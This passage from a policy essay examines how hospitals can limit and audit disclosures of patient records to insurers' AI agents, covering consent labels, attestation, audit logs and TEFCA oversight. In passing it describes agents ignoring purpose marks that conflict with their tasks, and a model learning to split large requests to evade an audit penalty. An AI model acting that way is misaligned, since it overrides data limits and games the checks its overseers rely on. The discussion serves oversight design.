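In July 2026, CHAI, a coalition of health systems and AI developers, published a guide that applies the same idea to AI agents. CHAI found that MCP and A2A don't carry the context that health care needs, and proposed extensions to both. Every tool call and every handoff between agents would include the purpose of use and what the patient has consented to. An agent further down the chain would have to decline work that the patient never agreed to.

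In the knee case, the X-ray report would reach the marketing agent marked "payment", with no consent to marketing, so the agent would have to refuse it. This puts the check where the misuse would happen, which no filter at the hospital can do. It also suits agents better than a label on a file, because the purpose would accompany a request even when it contained no record.

However, the consent data would often be empty because nobody had requested consent. HIPAA lets a hospital send evidence for payment without the patient's consent, so an agent that required it would refuse even the knee review. With insurers, agents would have to rely mostly on the purpose data.

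CHAI's guide also relies on the receiving agent to apply the rule even when it conflicts with the agent's task. A marketing agent told to find customers with knee problems may overlook the mark because it conflicts with those instructions, and a language model that reads "payment only" in its input may not follow it. The insurer would do better to have ordinary software check the mark before the agent sees the data. CHAI warns that fixed, validated software would serve many workflows better than an agent.

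### What makes a recipient obey?

A label can't enforce limits on use by itself. HL7 describes labels as "most effective in fully trusted environments", where all the parties have agreed to respect them. A hospital can base that trust on a contract, certified software or protected hardware.

A contract can oblige the insurer to enforce the labels, keep them attached and impose the same terms on anyone who receives the data next. HL7's guide assumes an agreement of this kind. The contract covers people as well as software and can forbid uses that no label describes. But the hospital may never find out about a breach. GuardDog sent records to law firms even though it used a network whose members had agreed to rules about purpose.

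An earlier draft, HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy* (2021), tried to automate part of the agreement. The recipient's software would publish a statement of which labels it could handle, and the sender would compare that statement with its own requirements before releasing anything. Later, the sender could check the record's history to see whether anyone had changed the label. This would catch an insurer whose software ignored labels, but not one that declared support for them and then copied the text into an unlabelled message.

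Certification would replace the recipient's own statement with an outside test. ONC (formerly ASTP), the federal health IT office, runs a voluntary certification programme for health software. Its *§170.315(b)(8) Security tags* (2024) sets out a test for software that receives summary records tagged as restricted and subject to limits on redisclosure. A companion criterion covers sending them. Passing shows that the software can handle a tagged document, but not that every agent connected to it will respect the tag.

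Federal policy has been moving away from such detailed tests. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed both security-tag criteria for removal. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the final rule cut 14 criteria and revised seven. ONC says in the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that it wants to focus on FHIR and make room for newer standards such as MCP. Future criteria could in principle require agents to carry purpose and consent data. For now, a hospital should ask what a certificate covers before relying on it.

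Protected hardware offers stronger evidence about what the recipient is running. In a process called remote attestation, the insurer would run its review agent in an isolated part of a processor, which would sign a fingerprint of the software loaded there. The hospital would compare the fingerprint with that of a version it had approved, and send the key to the encrypted X-ray report only if they matched. If the approved software had no connection to the marketing agent, it couldn't send the report to that agent directly.

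*CAAM* (2026), a draft internet standard that has not been adopted, combines attestation of an agent's runtime environment with limits on the purposes for which it may delegate to another agent. *PAP* (2026), a related draft that has also not been adopted, uses signed mandates. Each mandate states what an agent may do, what it may disclose and when the permission expires, and links to the mandate above it. The review agent could then prove its authority to hold the eight entries, and the marketing agent would have no mandate to show.

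Hardware has limits too. A fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show that the software's rules are right, or that a language model inside it will always follow them. The protection also ends when the data leaves the isolated environment. A doctor at the insurer may have to read the X-ray report before refusing the operation, and can then copy it into an email. The hospital would also need to approve each new version of the insurer's software. That might be practical for one large insurer, but hardly for hundreds of requesters.

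For routine knee operations, the hospital can probably get no more today than a contract and labels that ordinary software enforces. The insurer could still misuse whatever it receives, so the number of entries the hospital sends still matters. If the controls fail completely, the marketing agent can obtain eight entries about a knee, whereas it could also have obtained the psychiatric notes and addiction treatment records if the hospital had sent the whole chart.

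## What can audits and penalties add?

If the insurer's marketing agent gets the knee patient's X-ray report in breach of a contract, the hospital's filters can no longer help. An audit, which checks afterwards what agents requested, received and did, could still detect the misuse, and a penalty could discourage the insurer from repeating it. Among hospital staff, detection followed by a simple warning has worked very well. Software can't be deterred by the threat of losing a job, as staff can, so any deterrent has to work on the organisation that runs it.

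### What becomes visible later

A false purpose is easier to detect later. Suppose a rehabilitation clinic's agent obtained the patient's chart "for treatment" in March, when the hospital had only the clinic's code as evidence. By June the clinic should have a visit note, a bill or a cancelled appointment, and an auditor can ask for it. One missing document proves little, but a clinic with no such records for any of its last 300 patients was almost certainly not treating them.

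Carequality's review of Particle Health's customers was a check of this kind. *Carequality releases findings in Epic, startup dispute*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes an Epic spokesperson as saying the review confirmed that some customers had falsely claimed to be treating patients. The spokesperson said three were suspended or facing other sanctions, including one that supplied records to class action law firms.

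Checks made before records are released can't detect later misuse. Epic, for example, began to suspect Health Gorilla's clients when law firms appeared to have patients' records.

Some harm also appears only across many requests. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that the unit of harm for agents is a sequence of actions, not a single one. A hospital that keeps a running total of what each agent has requested can stop one from collecting a chart 50 entries at a time. But it can't see that the same company is making similar requests to 40 other hospitals, so someone has to compare the hospitals' logs.

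Auditors don't need to read every request to find a pattern. If they check a random 1% and always recognise an over-broad request, the chance of catching a requester that makes n such requests is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If auditors check a random 1% of requests, the chance that they check at least one of an agent's improper requests is 1% if it makes one, 63% if it makes 100 and 95% if it makes 300. Random checks would therefore soon catch an insurer's agent that always asks for the complete chart, but would probably miss a clinic that lies once about one patient.

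### What a log must hold

*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes that a record should be sufficient to determine what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. For the knee request, that would take at least the following:

| What to record | Example | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and department represented | The insurer's authorisation department | Both sides |
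| Chain of delegation | A reviewer, the insurer's agent and any agent it called | The insurer |
| Stated purpose and task | Payment, to decide on this operation | Both sides |
| Items requested | The complete chart | Both sides |
| Items released, and the rule that allowed it | Eight entries, under the knee protocol | The hospital |
| Items used | The entries that the insurer's agent opened and relied on | The insurer |

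Comparing the rows can improve minimisation as well as expose violations. A large gap between the items requested and the items released shows that the insurer's agent asks for too much. If that agent never opens the physiotherapy summary in 1,000 cases, the summary may not belong on the protocol. The log also has to include everything an agent read, because its answer may not mention all of it.

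General-purpose logs may leave out the fields auditors most need to check data minimisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample A2A log entry with the identities of both agents, the task number, the permissions and the outcome. The sample has no field for the purpose of the request or the entries released, so an auditor would see that a permitted request had succeeded but not whether it returned 8 entries or 200.

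Auditors can't always reconstruct the chain of delegation from logs. Suppose the insurer's agent is working on the knee decision and a fraud review of the same patient at the same time. Every log line may be correct, yet none may show which task a request served. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that audit logs and traces of cause and effect can't, in general, recover which actions belonged to one delegation. The agents have to record that link as they work. The paper's method records it without inspecting prompts or the data itself.

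Recording what an agent used is also difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging how retrieved information influenced a decision. Software can reliably record which entries the agent opened, but the agent's explanation of which ones affected its decision may be wrong.

The same document makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping logs coherent across organisations. The hospital and the insurer share no such layer, so they would need to agree on a common request number and on who may see each other's logs.

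The insurer might also alter its log after a complaint. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry gets a short digital fingerprint that depends on the one before:

fingerprintₙ = hash(entryₙ, fingerprintₙ₋₁)

Changing a log entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. An insurer that controls the whole log could recalculate them to hide the change, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to the hospital or another outsider. This would reveal any later changes to those entries, but not a false purpose logged from the start or a request the agent never logged.

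### The log as a second chart

A log that copies every request and reply soon contains much of the chart. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log is a valuable target because it may hold the full task, the agent's intermediate reasoning, personal data and details of access credentials. The paper suggests encrypting selected fields, restricting access by purpose and limiting how long the organisation keeps the log.

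The hospital could record reference numbers instead of text, so that "entry 114" stands for the steroid injection. An auditor would look up the entry only when necessary. But even a short log can reveal that the patient had addiction treatment, for example by stating that the agent withheld nine addiction-treatment entries. The hospital therefore shouldn't send its full log to the insurer, even to prove that it handled the request properly.

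### What patients can find out

Patients themselves have a limited right to audit disclosures. Under section 164.528 of the HIPAA regulations, a patient can ask a hospital for an "accounting of disclosures" covering the previous six years. For each disclosure, the hospital must give the date, the recipient, a brief description of the data and the purpose.

The accounting leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, so the knee patient's accounting wouldn't show the insurer's request, whether the hospital sent 8 entries or 200. The exclusion covers only genuine treatment, so a disclosure to a clinic that lied about treating the patient should be listed. But the hospital would leave it off because it believed the clinic, and the patient, who would recognise the lie, would never see the claim.

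Congress tried to close part of this gap in 2009, when it told HHS to include treatment, payment and operations disclosures made through electronic records over the previous three years. HHS proposed rules in 2011 that would have required a report of everyone who had viewed a patient's electronic record. Hospitals objected to the cost, and in 2018 HHS said it intended to withdraw the proposal.

The objection about the cost of recording disclosures is weaker for agents, because software that answers a request can record the disclosure at the same time. A patient with a long illness might still get a list of thousands of lines. A short notice such as "A clinic in Ohio requested your whole chart for treatment" would be more useful, and the patient's own agent could pick it out of the list.

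### Does detection deter people?

Unauthorised access by employees causes about a quarter of breaches of protected health information, according to *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). The paper reports a trial at a large academic medical centre involving 444 employees who had looked at patients' data without authorisation. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them. Only 4 of the warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 who got no warning (40%), a reduction of about 95%.

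This is a very large effect for an email, but the trial was not randomised and covered only one hospital. One of its three authors worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to records. The results include only the repeat access that the hospital detected. The warning went to people who had already broken the rules, so the trial doesn't establish how well audits prevent a first offence.

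More severe threats may add less than expected. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed staff at one medical centre in Taiwan. The more closely employees thought the hospital monitored their computers, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to comply. The survey used a convenience sample and measured intentions rather than behaviour, but together with the email trial it suggests that knowing someone is watching may account for much of the deterrent effect.

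### Would it work on software?

The results of the email trial don't apply directly to agents. An agent has no career or reputation to protect, and it starts its next session without the warning unless someone saves it. A warning saved as an instruction would be no more reliable than other instructions, which models sometimes fail to follow.

The organisation running the agent can respond to a warning, and in one respect this is easier than retraining hospital staff. A hospital manager has to change the habits of 219 employees, while one change to an agent's permissions corrects every copy immediately. The warning should therefore go to someone with the authority to make that change. It should also go quickly, because an agent can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone reads a monthly report.

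During training, developers can penalise a model for requesting more data than it needs, as Yang and colleagues did. This changes the model's behaviour through training rather than through the threat of detection. However, if the penalty depends on an audit that flags large requests, the model may learn to split a request for 200 entries into smaller ones instead of asking for fewer entries overall.

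### Who pays for an agent's request?

HIPAA's civil penalties apply to covered entities and business associates. Software is neither, so regulators will probably treat a request from the insurer's agent as a request from the insurer. If a contractor runs the agent, the contractor can be liable for its own violations. The insurer can be liable too if the contractor is legally its agent, which depends largely on how much control the insurer has over the work. The penalties usually don't apply to the developer of the underlying model unless it handles PHI for the insurer or the contractor, although the insurer might recover some of its losses from the developer under a contract. These rules are largely untested on AI agents that choose their own requests.

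HIPAA's civil penalties also rise with the organisation's fault, from violations it could not reasonably have known about to wilful neglect, and criminal penalties require someone to have acted knowingly. If a developer sets "treatment" as an agent's default code by mistake, the first false request may bring only a small penalty. Once an auditor has reported the error, an insurer that does not correct it will find it much harder to claim it did not know. An audit can therefore increase the penalty for the next violation even if it leads to none for the first.

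Hospitals also face penalties for sharing too little, which work against the penalties for sharing too much. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS announces new oversight measures for TEFCA, touts 1B health records exchanged* reports that people had filed more than 1,500 information-blocking complaints through the federal portal by June 2026. These complaints add to the pressure on hospitals to release too much.

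### TEFCA's new oversight

TEFCA had exchanged about 10 million records by January 2025 and more than 1 billion by June 2026, Healthcare Dive reported. That growth took about 17 months, although HHS described it as happening "in less than one year". The total reached 1.5 billion by August, according to the August edition of the Sequoia Project's *RCE Monthly Information Call* (2026). The veterans' and defence health systems joined in November (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care*).

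Oversight has grown much more slowly. In January 2026, more than 75 health systems told federal officials in writing that "bad actors" were obtaining patients' records. They argued that decentralised oversight and self-attestation, in which requesters vouch for themselves, were not enough to protect patients. TEFCA tightened its vetting of clinics in August, but a clinic that passes still vouches for its own purpose in each query.

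In June the federal health IT office, ONC, hired the contractor Alliance Global Tech to check whether TEFCA's members follow its rules. The contract pays about $1.28 million for the first year, and extensions to June 2031 could bring the total to $5.62 million. At TEFCA's early 2026 rate of about 4.6 million documents a day, the first year's budget comes to less than a tenth of a cent per document.

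The contractor therefore has to rely heavily on software. According to Fierce Healthcare, Inside Health Policy reported that the company was using AI to flag members for experts and officials to review. That report relied on the company's website, which no longer mentions TEFCA. Even if software flagged only one document in 10,000, reviewers would have about 460 a day to examine. *TEFCA Expansion Signals Heightened Federal Scrutiny of Health Information Sharing* (Maitland, 2026) notes that commentators questioned the company's limited background in health IT, while supporters thought an outsider might be more neutral in an industry full of disputes.

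ONC began additional reviews of the networks and their participants. It asked the Sequoia Project to assess how the 11 QHINs ensure compliance, including how they admit participants and monitor them afterwards. According to the Sequoia Project's July presentation, the QHINs submitted information about their own practices. That is a reasonable start, but the review also needs evidence from sources other than the QHINs, because complaints about self-attestation partly prompted it.

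As of early December 2026, the reviews don't appear to have produced any public findings. The Sequoia Project's *Events, Webinars and Presentations* lists the agendas of its monthly calls from September to November, and none includes results. So it is too early to tell whether the new oversight has found false purposes, or how common they are.

### Penalties for networks and their clients

The Sequoia Project's *Consequences for QHIN Non-Compliance* (2026) sets out the penalties for QHINs, which took effect in June 2026. They start with written warnings, compulsory remediation plans and closer monitoring. A QHIN can also lose the right to add participants or send queries, and the most serious penalty is removal from TEFCA. A QHIN can face these penalties for failing to make its participants comply, which gives it a reason to monitor them after admission.

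The permitted penalties don't include fines. Suspension could cost a QHIN far more than a fine, but it would also cut off honest clinics that use the same network, so regulators may hesitate to impose it. ONC has said it will refer possible fraud to the Justice Department and to the HHS units that enforce HIPAA and investigate fraud. These bodies can impose or seek penalties that the network can't.

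The Sequoia Project has also proposed a shared list of organisations that were suspended or removed, or that withdrew, in connection with misuse, a complaint or an investigation. Every QHIN would have to check the list before connecting a client. This could stop an expelled company from moving to another network, but it wouldn't stop a new company from taking over under a different name, which the plaintiffs in the Epic suit allege has happened. The list would be confidential and available only to people with a business need for it. The proposal was still a draft in August.

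A rule in force since September addresses part of the problem by requiring nearly every entry in TEFCA's directory to carry a federal tax number, so investigators can see which entries belong to the same legal entity. Existing participants have at least six months to comply. Only the QHINs, the Sequoia Project and, on request, ONC can see the numbers, so a hospital's agent can't use them to check a requester. A separate shell company can also get its own number.

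### Does an audit come too late?

*Auditable Agents* considers the objection that blocking bad actions as they happen matters more than auditing them later. This objection is strong for medical records. A court ordered GuardDog to delete the records it had obtained, but a lawyer who has read a diagnosis still knows it after the record is deleted. An auditor who discovers in June that the insurer received 14 psychiatric notes in March can't undo the disclosure, and telling the patient may be the only remedy.

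One argument for audits is that they can test whether a stated purpose was true, while checks in advance can confirm only that it is allowed. This is true of later use, because no check in March can show what the insurer will do with the X-ray report in May. The argument is less convincing for treatment claims, because the hospital could catch some false ones before releasing the chart by asking the patient or requiring the clinic to identify an appointment.

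Audits can also protect later patients if the hospital uses the results to decide how to handle new requests. It could automatically answer routine requests only from organisations when past audits have confirmed their stated purposes, and send all other requests to staff. New clinics would have no audit record, so the hospital could start with small releases and check each one. This would not protect the first patient whose chart a dishonest clinic obtains, which is a reason to include only what the task requires in the first release.
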